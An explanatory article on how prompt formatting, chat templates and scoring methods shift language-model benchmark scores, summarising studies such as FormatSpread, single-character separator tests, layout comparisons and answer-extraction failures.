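# Prompt format sensitivity and its dependence on how a language model was trained

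## What does a language model see when it is given a test question?

Prompt format sensitivity is the tendency of a language model's test score to change when the format of the prompt changes but the content of the questions does not. The format includes the labels in front of a question, the punctuation between its parts, any solved examples that come first, and the markers that show a chat model where each message starts and ends. Changing the format can move a score by a few points or by dozens. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that people use these scores to compare models, to decide whether a model is suitable for deployment, and to consider whether it needs specific regulation. Testers therefore need to be able to explain why a score changed.

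### Tokens and training

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. A program called a tokenizer cuts the input into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the list. The letter "B" and the same letter with a space in front of it can be different tokens with different numbers, even though a reader might not notice the space.

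The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every item in its vocabulary as the next token. To produce text, software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The central point of Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* is that language models all continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they were trained for chat. A test question is therefore the start of a text, and the model's answer is a continuation of it.

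Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest, pretraining, uses a huge body of text and produces a base model, which can continue text but hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Post-training then uses example requests and replies, usually in one fixed conversation layout, to turn the base model into an instruction-tuned model. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish their training data, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion in intermediate stages and 45 billion in post-training. This model therefore learns its conversation layout from less than 1% of its training tokens.

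The two kinds of model are less distinct than their names suggest. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), intermediate training includes multiple-choice questions, which the developers made from Reddit discussions in seven task formats. It also includes a sample of the requests and replies from an earlier model's chat training. The developers separated those messages with blank lines and left out the chat markers until fine-tuning, so an Olmo 3 base model has been trained on many exam questions but no chat markers. A model's training distribution is the range of inputs it was trained on and their relative frequencies, and readers cannot tell what that distribution contains from the word "base" alone.

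### One question in three formats

Suppose a tester wants to find out whether a model knows which planet is closest to the Sun, and offers four options. The first version is plain text with two solved examples:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Question: Which of these is a star?
A. The Moon
B. The Sun
C. Mars
D. Halley's Comet
Answer: B

Question: Which planet has the largest mass?
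A. Jupiter
B. Earth
C. Venus
D. Neptune
Answer: A

Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Earth
C. Mercury
D. Mars
Answer:
```

This is a few-shot prompt, which shows several solved examples before the question the model has to answer. After two blocks that end in "Answer:" and a letter, another letter is a likely continuation. For a base model, which has had no assistant training, this pattern largely takes the place of an instruction.

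Only the last question and its four options belong to the test item. The tester chose the opening sentence, the words "Question" and "Answer", the capital letters and full stops that label the options, the line breaks, and the number, selection and order of the examples. The tester also chose, perhaps without noticing, two examples whose answers are B and A, while the right answer to the real question is C.

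Established test programs differ in these details. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that ran MMLU, a widely used benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Users of any of the three would have reported the result as an MMLU score. The benchmark's original code used the opening sentence but put no label before the question. HELM, a test suite from Stanford, added the label "Question:". An early 2023 version of the LM Evaluation Harness, the open-source program that Biderman and colleagues maintain, left out the opening sentence and put "Choices:" above the options.

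One of the tester's choices is invisible in the text of the prompt. The prompt above ends with a colon, and the tester must choose whether the grading program treats the next space as its own token or as part of the same token as the answer letter. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), joining the space to the letter raised every tested model's accuracy on MMLU and changed which model ranked first.

The second version uses a chat template, a rule that converts a list of messages into one string of tokens in the format the model was trained to process as a conversation. Most templates mark the structure with special tokens, which are vocabulary items the developer reserves for this purpose. The table shows the planet question as an instruction-tuned Llama model would receive it, with the special tokens described in words. The layout follows Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation.

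| Order | Piece of the input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beginning-of-text marker | Template |
| 2 | Role header: an opening marker, the word "system", a closing marker | Template |
| 3 | Two lines of dates, then "You are a helpful assistant" | Meta's example; the tester can change it |
| 4 | End-of-turn marker | Template |
| 5 | Role header with the word "user" | Template |
| 6 | "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and the four lettered options | Test item; the tester chose the lettering |
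| 7 | "Reply with one letter." | Tester |
| 8 | End-of-turn marker | Template |
| 9 | Role header with the word "assistant", after which the input stops | Template |

The beginning-of-text marker shows where the prompt starts. Meta also puts it in front of plain text for its base models, so the first version of the question would normally open with a token that the tester never typed. The end-of-turn marker closes each message in the input. When the model generates this marker, the surrounding software treats the reply as complete and stops generation. Without a stopping signal, the model could go on to write the user's next message.

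Meta's *Llama 3* specifies that a Llama 3 prompt always ends with the last user message followed by the assistant's header. It ends there because an instruction-tuned model has been trained on complete conversations, in which the header marks where each reply begins. Raschka, who writes guides to training language models, notes that many developers compute the training error only on the reply and use the earlier messages as context. The model thus learns to start its answers at the end of the header. Hugging Face warns that without the header, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

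Special tokens get their function entirely from training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers gave each new chat marker a random embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model) and left it unchanged throughout pretraining. In the larger of the two models, the mismatch between these random embeddings and the trained ones destabilised the next stage. The developers then set each marker's starting embedding to the average of the embeddings of the ordinary tokens that spell its name, and briefly trained only the outer layers so that the new embeddings could adjust.

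A template is specific to a particular trained model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different markers. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes the specific formatter that Google used to train its earlier instruction-tuned Gemma models, and its *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes the new markers introduced with Gemma 4. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a layout that labels each part of the output with a channel, so that software can separate the reasoning from the final answer. OpenAI warns that these models will not work correctly in any other format.

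The template sets the markers, but the tester can still replace the system message, switch a reasoning mode on or off in models that have one, or write the first words of the model's reply. The tester also chooses how to present solved examples. By default, according to LM Evaluation Harness' *Chat Templates*, the program presents each example as an earlier exchange in which the user asked a question and the assistant replied with the right letter. A tester can turn this off and keep the examples together as ordinary text, so that the model receives them as part of a request rather than as questions it has already answered.

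The third version is the question alone:

```
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
```

Leaving things out of a prompt is also a formatting choice. A base model might continue this line with the answer or with a second quiz question, since either could plausibly come next in a document. Removing the options also changes the task, because the model can no longer reach the answer by ruling out the other three planets. A gap between this score and the first two would therefore reflect changes in both format and content.

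Even when a tester types only a question, the model often receives more text than that. When people send messages through a commercial service, the provider's software applies the template, which can add words of its own. If a conversation has no system message, the template for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, inserts a short system prompt naming the model and the types of input it handles.

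### From output to score

The tester still has to turn the model's output into a mark. In log-likelihood scoring the model writes nothing. The program takes each answer option, looks up the probability that the model assigns to it as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. For a prompt *x* and an option *y* made up of *m* tokens, the quantity is

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

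If the options are single letters, each sum usually has one term. If they are whole phrases, longer options tend to get lower sums, because every extra token adds a term that is zero or negative. Some programs therefore divide the sum by the option's length in tokens or bytes. Biderman and colleagues describe several such corrections.

The alternative is to let the model write a reply and grade the text. This requires answer extraction, in which a program finds the final answer in the reply, often by searching for a fixed pattern. If the program searches only for a letter, a model that replies "It is Mercury" gets no credit.

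Log-likelihood scoring and grading the written reply can give different results for the same model on the same prompt. In an invented example from Hugging Face, the correct letter is the most probable of the four answer letters, but the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is "Zygote". The model would be marked right under log-likelihood scoring but wrong if its written reply were graded. Outside testers often cannot choose between the methods because many commercial services do not disclose the probabilities.

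A harness is the software that builds the prompts for a test. If the test involves tools, such as a web browser or a command line, the harness also offers them to the model, runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tests, from the agent harness, which lets a model act over many steps. It adds that a test of an agent is a test of the model and its harness together.

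Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform a task as well as it can. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists techniques that include better prompts, access to tools, and generating several replies and keeping the best. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that without this effort, testers may badly underestimate what a model can do and what a skilled malicious user could get out of it. Finding a format in which the model works well is one of the more basic parts of elicitation.

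### What a change of score could mean

When the prompt and the scoring method change together, it is hard to tell from the scores which one caused a difference. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 base model far weaker than current ones, on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option science questions. The model scored 72.4% when the prompt held only the question and the program compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. It scored 26.5%, close to chance, when the prompt listed lettered options and the program compared the letters.

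The higher score is good evidence that the model had much of the relevant knowledge. The lower score might reflect a real inability to connect an answer with its letter, a flaw in the test that made it measure something other than science knowledge, or the Pile, the collection of text on which the model was trained. Biderman and colleagues looked at the model's completions and attribute the low score to a failure to follow the lettered format. They add that if this format had been standard from the start, researchers could plausibly have judged the Pile to be worthless and spent a long time trying to fix the wrong problem. When a newer model's score on a harder test changes with the format, it is similarly unclear whether the change reflects the model's ability, the test, or the model's training.

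## How far do scores move when only the formatting changes?

To measure the effect of formatting, a tester has to change only the presentation and keep the questions, solved examples and scoring method the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) did this for hundreds of formats at a time in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, using a method they named FormatSpread. Their best-known result is a 76-point difference in accuracy between two formats of the same task. Later researchers still cite it, though the models tested are now old.

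### How FormatSpread generates equivalent formats

FormatSpread builds each format from a small grammar. The basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Question", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. If *d* is the descriptor, *f* is a rule for capital letters and *s* is the separator, a field has the form

$$f(d)\; s\; \langle \text{text} \rangle$$

A second rule joins several fields with a spacing string, such as a line break or a semicolon. A third builds lists of options and sets whether their labels are numbers, letters or Roman numerals, and whether the labels are in brackets. In the planet example, "Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and "QUESTION - Which planet is closest to the Sun?" are two forms of the same field.

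Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, so the program can't replace "Question" with "Problem". If it relabels options A and B as I and II, it makes the same change in the instruction and the solved examples to keep the prompt coherent. Rules about line breaks exclude layouts that people would be unlikely to write. The researchers acknowledge that some of the remaining choices are unusual, such as a double colon after a label.

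The spread is the best score minus the worst score across a set of equivalent formats. For formats $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, a dataset $D$ and an accuracy measure $m$,

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

A model that scores 70% in its best format and 58% in its worst has a spread of 12 points.

### How the search works

Running 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 answers for one model on one task. To reduce the cost, FormatSpread treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, which takes its name from a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, and its payout is its accuracy. The program chooses which format to try next by Thompson sampling:

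1. It gives every format the same starting estimate, which comes from the accuracy of the task's original format. The estimate is a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each accuracy between 0 and 1 is. The curve has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). The researchers set β to 5, so if the original format scored 60%, α is 7.5.
2. It draws one random accuracy from each format's curve.
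3. It runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions that it has not yet tried in that format.
4. It adds the number of right answers to that format's α and the number of wrong answers to its β. This moves the curve towards the observed accuracy and makes it narrower.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has used half the budget. It then searches for the worst format by choosing the lowest draw each time, and keeps the counts from the first half.

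Formats with poor early results rarely produce the highest draw, so most of the budget goes to more promising formats. A format with few results still has a wide curve, so it sometimes produces a high draw and gets tested again after an unlucky first batch. With 51,200 answers, Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread over 320 formats, while dividing the same budget equally among the formats came within 4 points.

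Sclar and colleagues took random formats, changed one feature and then another, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce. A small improvement therefore gives little guidance about where to look next, which is a good reason to avoid the simpler method of starting with one format and keeping any small change that raises the score.

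### Results on 53 tasks

The tests covered 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions collection, using three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. Within each task, the choice and order of the solved examples stayed fixed. With only ten random formats per task, the spread in scores between formats had a median of 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples. The 76-point difference came from LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

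The researchers then ran 320 formats on two models that were more expensive to test. The median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for LLaMA-2-70B, and the maximums were 56 and 87.6. GPT-3.5's full probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers checked whether its written output began with the right answer. For LLaMA-2-70B, they took the most probable option as the model's answer. On the smaller open models, checking the written output gave larger spreads than comparing probabilities, so the difference in scoring is unlikely to explain why GPT-3.5's median spread was smaller.

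One of the tasks, task385, presents a passage, a question and three options. GPT-3.5 scored 46% in this format:

```
Context:: <text>;
Question:: <text>;
Options:: a)::: <text>
 b)::: <text>
 c)::: <text>;
Answer::
```

It scored 10% in this one:

```
Context:<text>. Question:<text>. Options:
[i] <text>[ii] <text>[iii] <text>. Answer:
```

The spread is therefore 36 points. Both versions have the same fields in the same order, but the second runs the fields together, uses single colons, and labels the options with Roman numerals in square brackets. The higher-scoring version has the stranger punctuation, though most people would probably find neither hard to understand.

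Random guessing among three options would give about 33%, so a score of 10% needs explaining. GPT-3.5 may often have written something that did not begin with a valid label, which the program would have marked wrong. But invalid answers can't fully explain the low scores on this task, because LLaMA-2-70B's score ranged from 11% to 38% even though its scoring method always selected a valid option.

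On other tasks, the format hardly mattered. In a task that involved classifying comments, GPT-3.5 scored 84% with the best of 320 formats and 83% with the worst.

### Ranking reversals

Changing the format can also change which of two models appears better. Sclar and colleagues calculated the probability that a model leading another by at least 2 points in one format would trail it by at least 2 points in a different format. For LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, the probability was 0.141, even though one model is more than five times the size of the other. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions.

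The better of two formats for one model is often the worse one for another, so changing the format can change the models' order as well as their scores. The researchers took pairs of formats and checked whether the one that was worse for one model was also worse for another. It was for 57% of pairs with LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, and for 61% with Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

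A benchmark that uses one fixed format gives every model the same prompt, but that prompt may be among the best for one model and among the worst for another. Adding questions doesn't correct this, because the new questions use the same format. Averaging over many formats helps because formats that favour one model are offset by formats that favour another. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores across plausible formats, though they consider a single format reasonable for someone building a product around one model who only needs a prompt that works.

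### The worst case, the typical case and chance

A spread measures only the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Sclar and colleagues also measured the effect of single small changes, such as a different separator. When the program compared option probabilities, 11% of these changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more. They also ran 500 formats of 30 tasks on LLaMA-2-7B and found that the median task had a standard deviation of about 4 points across formats. A format picked at random would usually score within several points of the average, and a gap as large as the 76-point case would be rare.

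The spread also depends on how many formats the tester tries. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. It's therefore misleading to compare a spread over four formats directly with one over 320.

Part of any spread is chance. Suppose that two formats are equally good for a model, but that switching between them changes whether the model is right on 20% of the questions in a 1,000-question test. If gains and losses are equally likely, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

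$$\sqrt{0.2 / 1000} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 points. If a tester tried ten such formats and subtracted the lowest score from the highest, the expected result would be about 3 points, even though no format was better than any other. On a test of 100 questions it would be about 10 points. The median of 7.5 points in the FormatSpread study is larger than this kind of chance would usually produce on 1,000 questions, and a difference of 50 points is far beyond it. A difference of 2 or 3 points between the best and worst of several formats may mean nothing.

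Repeating a test in the same format doesn't show how much the format affects the score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes rerunning a template, which tests whether the computation is repeatable, from changing the wording, the order of answers or the examples, which tests whether the measurement is robust. A model can score nearly the same in ten runs of one template and very differently with another template.

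### A single character between examples

The FormatSpread grammar can change several features at once. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates one solved example from the next. They tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. They put the examples and the final question in one user message inside each model's chat template. Using the LM Evaluation Harness, they tested instruction-tuned models from 2024 on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA.

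The table gives their results on MMLU, in percent.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Mean | Standard deviation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (ampersand) | 39.8 | 3.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (exclamation mark) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 73.7 | 4.1 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (exclamation mark) | 41.5 (hash) | 49.7 | 5.7 | 23.5 |
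| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (exclamation mark) | 30.8 (question mark) | 43.4 | 6.0 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (at sign) | 33.0 (question mark) | 69.3 | 8.8 | 45.6 |

Su and colleagues could put any of the three smaller models first by choosing the separator. However, the standard deviations are much smaller than the spreads, and a few characters account for some of the largest drops. GPT-4o scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the 30 separators. The researchers also had to extract its answers from written responses using their own rule, so grading may have contributed to its low scores. Gemma-2-9B's 16-point spread on CommonsenseQA came almost entirely from the question mark. It scored 65% with that separator and between 79% and 81.4% with the other 29.

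Separating examples with a line break, a more natural choice than a question mark, removes much of the risk of a low score for some models but not for all. Both Llama models got their best MMLU score with a line break or came within 0.2 points of it. Qwen2.5-7B, though, scored almost 13 points lower with a line break than with an exclamation mark.

The spread also depended on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, the four open models had spreads of 1.8 to 10.5 points. On CommonsenseQA, the spread was 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the larger model was more sensitive. Giving the models more examples did not solve the problem either. On Banking77, which involves sorting customers' messages to a bank into categories, the researchers gave the models between two and ten examples. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy could vary between 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a line break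 separated the examples.

Su and colleagues recommend naming the separator in a sentence at the start of the prompt. This raised the average score across separators for every model and benchmark they tested. On MMLU, the average rose by about 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B and about 3 for each Llama model. The effect on the spread was less consistent. On CommonsenseQA, the extra sentence cut Llama-3.1-70B's spread from 40 points to 18. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark, the average rose from 30% to 58%, but the spread grew from 29 points to 46 because scores rose far more with some separators than with others. These results are stronger evidence that the models could do more than their first scores suggested than that the extra sentence makes scores stable.

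Su and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a public set of conversations, once normally and once with random separators in the chat template. The random separators gave no consistent improvement. The normally tuned model's MMLU scores already varied little, lying between 57.0% and 58.1% with all 30 separators, a spread of 1.2 points. The paper gives no scores for this model before the tuning, so it is unclear whether the tuning made it steady. The result does show that changing the separator can have almost no effect on a small model's scores, even though it moves those of larger models by 20 points.

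### Layouts and paraphrases

The changes so far are small and local. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin's *Mind Your Format* (2024) is another study of this kind. He, Rungta and colleagues cite its warning that a fixed template can lead to misleading conclusions in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024). In their own study, they changed the layout of the whole prompt. They wrote the same instructions, examples and question as plain text, as Markdown (which marks headings and lists with symbols), and in JSON and YAML, two formats programmers use to store structured data. They tested two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

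The best layout for one model could be the worst for another. On MMLU, one version of GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown, while the November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 73.9% with JSON and about 81% with each of the other three formats. The largest difference occurred on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where an earlier GPT-4 version scored 76.2% with plain text and 22.0% with JSON. In the JSON replies, He and colleagues found that the model usually wrote out its reasoning but stopped before writing the program, so the low score reflects a real failure to finish the task but doesn't show that the model was unable to program.

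Most of the differences between the best and worst layouts were statistically significant, but the researchers picked out the best and worst layouts before testing, which makes small differences look more significant than they are. The prompts may also have differed slightly in content. For a task that involved extracting names from financial documents, the sample prompts in plain text, Markdown and JSON include an instruction for documents without any names, but the sample YAML prompt leaves it out. Both GPT-3.5 versions scored lowest with YAML on that task, and the missing instruction might be part of the reason.

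He and colleagues also compared the models' overall stability. They calculated the average distance of a model's scores from their mean, then divided it by that mean. The result stayed below 0.036 on every benchmark for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, but reached 0.176 for GPT-3.5. This suggests that stability improved between generations, at least within one company's models.

Paraphrasing an instruction changes its words but keeps its meaning, so it goes further than changing the formatting. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with various paraphrases, using more than 6.5 million test instances. The choice of paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their ranking. The same review reports that among Llama-2 chat models, the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter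 model to 0.156 for the 70-billion one, although the larger model had the higher average. Together with the separator results for Llama 3.1, this is evidence that size alone does not make a model robust.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared several kinds of change directly in open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Instead of accuracy they measured consistency. If a model answered $N_i$ versions of question *i*, and gave answer *y* in $n_i(y)$ of them, its consistency on that question is

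$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

A value of 1 means that every version received the same answer. On questions with a correct answer, average consistency was 0.94 for paraphrases and 0.87 for changes of layout. On questions about opinions and values, it was 0.89 for paraphrases and 0.74 for changes of layout. Layout had a larger effect than wording in these tests, especially on questions without a correct answer.

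Reordering the options had the largest effect, with a consistency of only 0.49 on the factual questions. That figure may understate consistency, because the researchers explain how they matched substituted labels to the original letters but don't clearly explain how they matched reordered options. If they compared only the letters, a model that chose the right answer both before and after it moved from position A to position C would have counted as inconsistent.

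### Models of 2025 and 2026

Many of the largest spreads come from models that are now several years old. The evidence suggests that formatting has a small effect on strong recent models when questions are short and have clear answers. The effect can still be large with long inputs and for certain combinations of model, format and task.

Scores varied least on the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports tests of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,037 LSAT questions. Each model answered with no added prompt, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a prompt that restricted the form of the answer. Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0% across the three conditions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 97.8% and 98.6%. None of the eight models showed a statistically significant difference between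 conditions.

A model that scores 98% has almost no room to improve with a better prompt, but its score could still drop substantially, and none of these prompts made that happen. However, the comparison covers only three conditions, none of which used the odd separators or labels that caused trouble for older models. A search over hundreds of formats might still find one that lowers the score.

Small models still show moderate effects on programming tasks. *dQwen3.5* (2026) describes a group of experimental diffusion models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. The developers tested them on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and replaced the benchmark's own start and end markers with standard Markdown code-block markers. This raised scores by 0.2 to 6.2 points among models with about 1.4 billion parameters or fewer. The gain shrank as the models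 grew, and the largest scored slightly lower with the Markdown markers.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested whether layout matters more when the model has more to handle. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. In the first experiment, each model wrote a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as including or avoiding particular words. Eliav presented the rules as Markdown, plain text, continuous prose or a table, and a program checked whether the essay followed each rule.

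The share of rules a model followed usually differed by about 2 points or less between Markdown and plain text. The largest consistent difference was in the bigger Qwen model, which did up to 4.8 points better with plain text. With 80 or more rules, almost no essay followed all of them in any layout. The effects of layout were generally small, but with 40 rules, the share Gemini 3.5 Flash followed was 18 points lower when the rules were written as prose than when they were in plain text. Eliav read the affected replies and found that many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's internal check of the rules.

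The second experiment tested recall. Eliav generated a long description of fictional places, guilds and creatures, and asked the models for facts that they could only have found in the text. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered nearly every question correctly in all four layouts. Beyond that, large differences appeared:

| Model and nominal length of text | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
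|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 82% | 38% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95% | 85% | 97% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 67% | 87% | 67% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 tokens | 100% | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Each figure comes from 20 questions that Eliav asked three times, so one question is worth 5 points. The differences for Gemini 3.5 Flash are about the size of a single question and could easily be chance. The 48-point spread for Claude Haiku 4.5 is much harder to attribute to chance. Length doesn't explain it, because plain text was the model's worst layout but used the fewest tokens of the four. Plain text was also the best layout for Claude Sonnet 5 at its longest input, so these results don't support a general rule about layout. About three quarters of Claude Sonnet 5's wrong answers with Markdown at that length were statements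 that it had insufficient information. The layout apparently affected how often the model declined to answer, as well as how well it could find the facts.

Frontier models can also fail abruptly on short inputs. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply legal rules, GPT-5.4 had to decide whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard prompt, which included several solved examples, it answered "yes" in 304 of 308 cases, and only about half of those answers were right. The model recovered with a simpler prompt and no examples, and the researchers attribute the low score to the prompt format rather than a limit on the model's ability. Removing the examples also changes the prompt's content, so this comparison isolates the effect of formatting less well than a change of separator would.

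The pattern across generations is therefore uneven. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that instruction-tuned models depend less on carefully written examples but can still be sensitive to the requested output format, the structure of the conversation and the available tools. The newer measurements fit the claim about examples fairly well, but they are harder to combine into a single trend because the researchers used different tasks and changed different features. None of these 2026 studies repeated the full FormatSpread search on a current frontier model, so no newer figure is directly comparable to the 7.5-point median from 2023.

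## How much of the variation comes from how answers are requested and graded?

A change of prompt format can lower a score because the model answers more questions wrongly or because the grading program fails to recognise right answers. Testers therefore have to check the grading before they attribute differences in scores between formats to the model.

### Three ways to score a multiple-choice question

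A program that uses log-likelihood scoring still needs a rule for which pieces of text to compare. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested three rules on 11 open models of that period:

- In letter scoring, the prompt lists all the options and the program compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.
- In hybrid scoring, the prompt is the same, but the program compares the probabilities of the options' full text, corrected for length.
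- In cloze scoring, the prompt leaves out the list of options. The program adds one option at a time after the question and picks the one with the highest length-corrected probability.

The table applies these rules to the planet question, with invented probabilities. The right answer is C, and each planet's name counts as one token.

| Option | Letter scoring | Hybrid scoring | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
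| A. Venus | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B. Earth | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| C. Mercury | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| D. Mars | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Letter scoring picks Venus, hybrid scoring picks Mercury and cloze scoring picks Earth, so the model gets the question right under only one rule. The model tends to choose the letter A whatever the question, which makes its answer wrong under letter scoring. Cloze scoring doesn't show the model a list of options, and "Earth" gets a high probability partly because it is a common word.

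Real models show large differences too. These are some of the scores that Alzahrani and colleagues report on MMLU without solved examples, in percent:

| Model | Letter scoring | Hybrid scoring | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 73.4 | 59.5 | 49.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 65.4 | 55.1 | 48.7 |
| Yi-6B | 61.1 | 44.9 | 42.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6 | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| phi-2 | 54.5 | 38.5 | 40.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 |

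Letter and hybrid scoring use identical prompts, so Yi-34B's 14-point drop between them comes entirely from which probabilities the program compared. Cloze scoring also removes the options from the prompt, so the task is somewhat different. On ARC-Challenge, Yi-34B scored 90.7% with letter scoring, 83.0% with hybrid and 61.5% with cloze.

The scoring rule also affects comparisons between models. With letter scoring, phi-2 leads Llama-2-7B by almost 13 points, but with cloze scoring the two are level. Yi-6B falls from third place to eighth. Among the 11 models, 13 of the 55 pairs change order between letter and cloze scoring. By contrast, replacing "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:" changed no model's score by more than 1.4 points.

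Letter scoring gives the highest scores here, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate measure. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 69.4% when the researchers moved every right answer to position B, but 28.2% when they moved them all to position D. Hybrid scoring reduced this bias for most models, so Alzahrani and colleagues recommend it despite the lower scores. They also suspect that Yi-6B's sharp drops reflect overfitting to the benchmark's style, but they could not check this because the model's training data is not public.

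All three rules can also give a different answer from the model's written reply, for example when the reply would start with "The answer is" instead of a letter. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by first-token probabilities and 50.8% by its written answers. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two scores were almost equal. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scoring was also more sensitive to the prompt format than written answers were. Some of the format sensitivity measured with letter probabilities may therefore disappear when the model writes its answer.

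### Being right and being read correctly

Grading written replies brings a different problem, because answer extraction can fail. Many programs then count the reply as wrong. If *r* is the share of replies that the program can read and *a* is the accuracy among those replies, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = r \times a$$

Suppose a model is correct in 70% of the replies that the grading program can read, and unreadable replies count as wrong. If the program can read 80% of the replies in one format and 98% in another, the model scores 0.56 in the first and 0.69 in the second. This gap of about 13 points comes entirely from the difference in how many replies the program can read.

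The share of replies from which a grading program can extract an answer can differ greatly between models and languages. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) told models to put the final answer in a box, and its program failed to extract an answer from 98% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies but only 13% of its English ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the main extraction rule in *ABCD* (2026) worked on over 95% of most models' replies but only about 70–80% of the replies from two DeepSeek models. *ABCD* used further rules to catch the rest, but relying on the main rule alone would have put the DeepSeek models at a disadvantage.

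A tester can instead leave unreadable replies out of the score, so the score is *a* rather than *r* × *a*. This makes little difference when nearly every reply is readable. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used both a model and a set of fixed patterns to extract answers, and had to exclude only 71 of 102,048 replies. But when many replies are unreadable, leaving them out can inflate a model's score, because the missing replies may come mostly from hard questions.

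In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained several models to reason in Greek. Their version of a Qwen model scored 83.3% on mathematics, against 92.9% for the original. Among replies that included the requested final line, their version scored 95.8% and the original 96.0%, so most of the apparent loss came from replies without that line. But their version left the line out of 18% of its replies, and if it did so mainly on harder questions, the second comparison understates the real loss.

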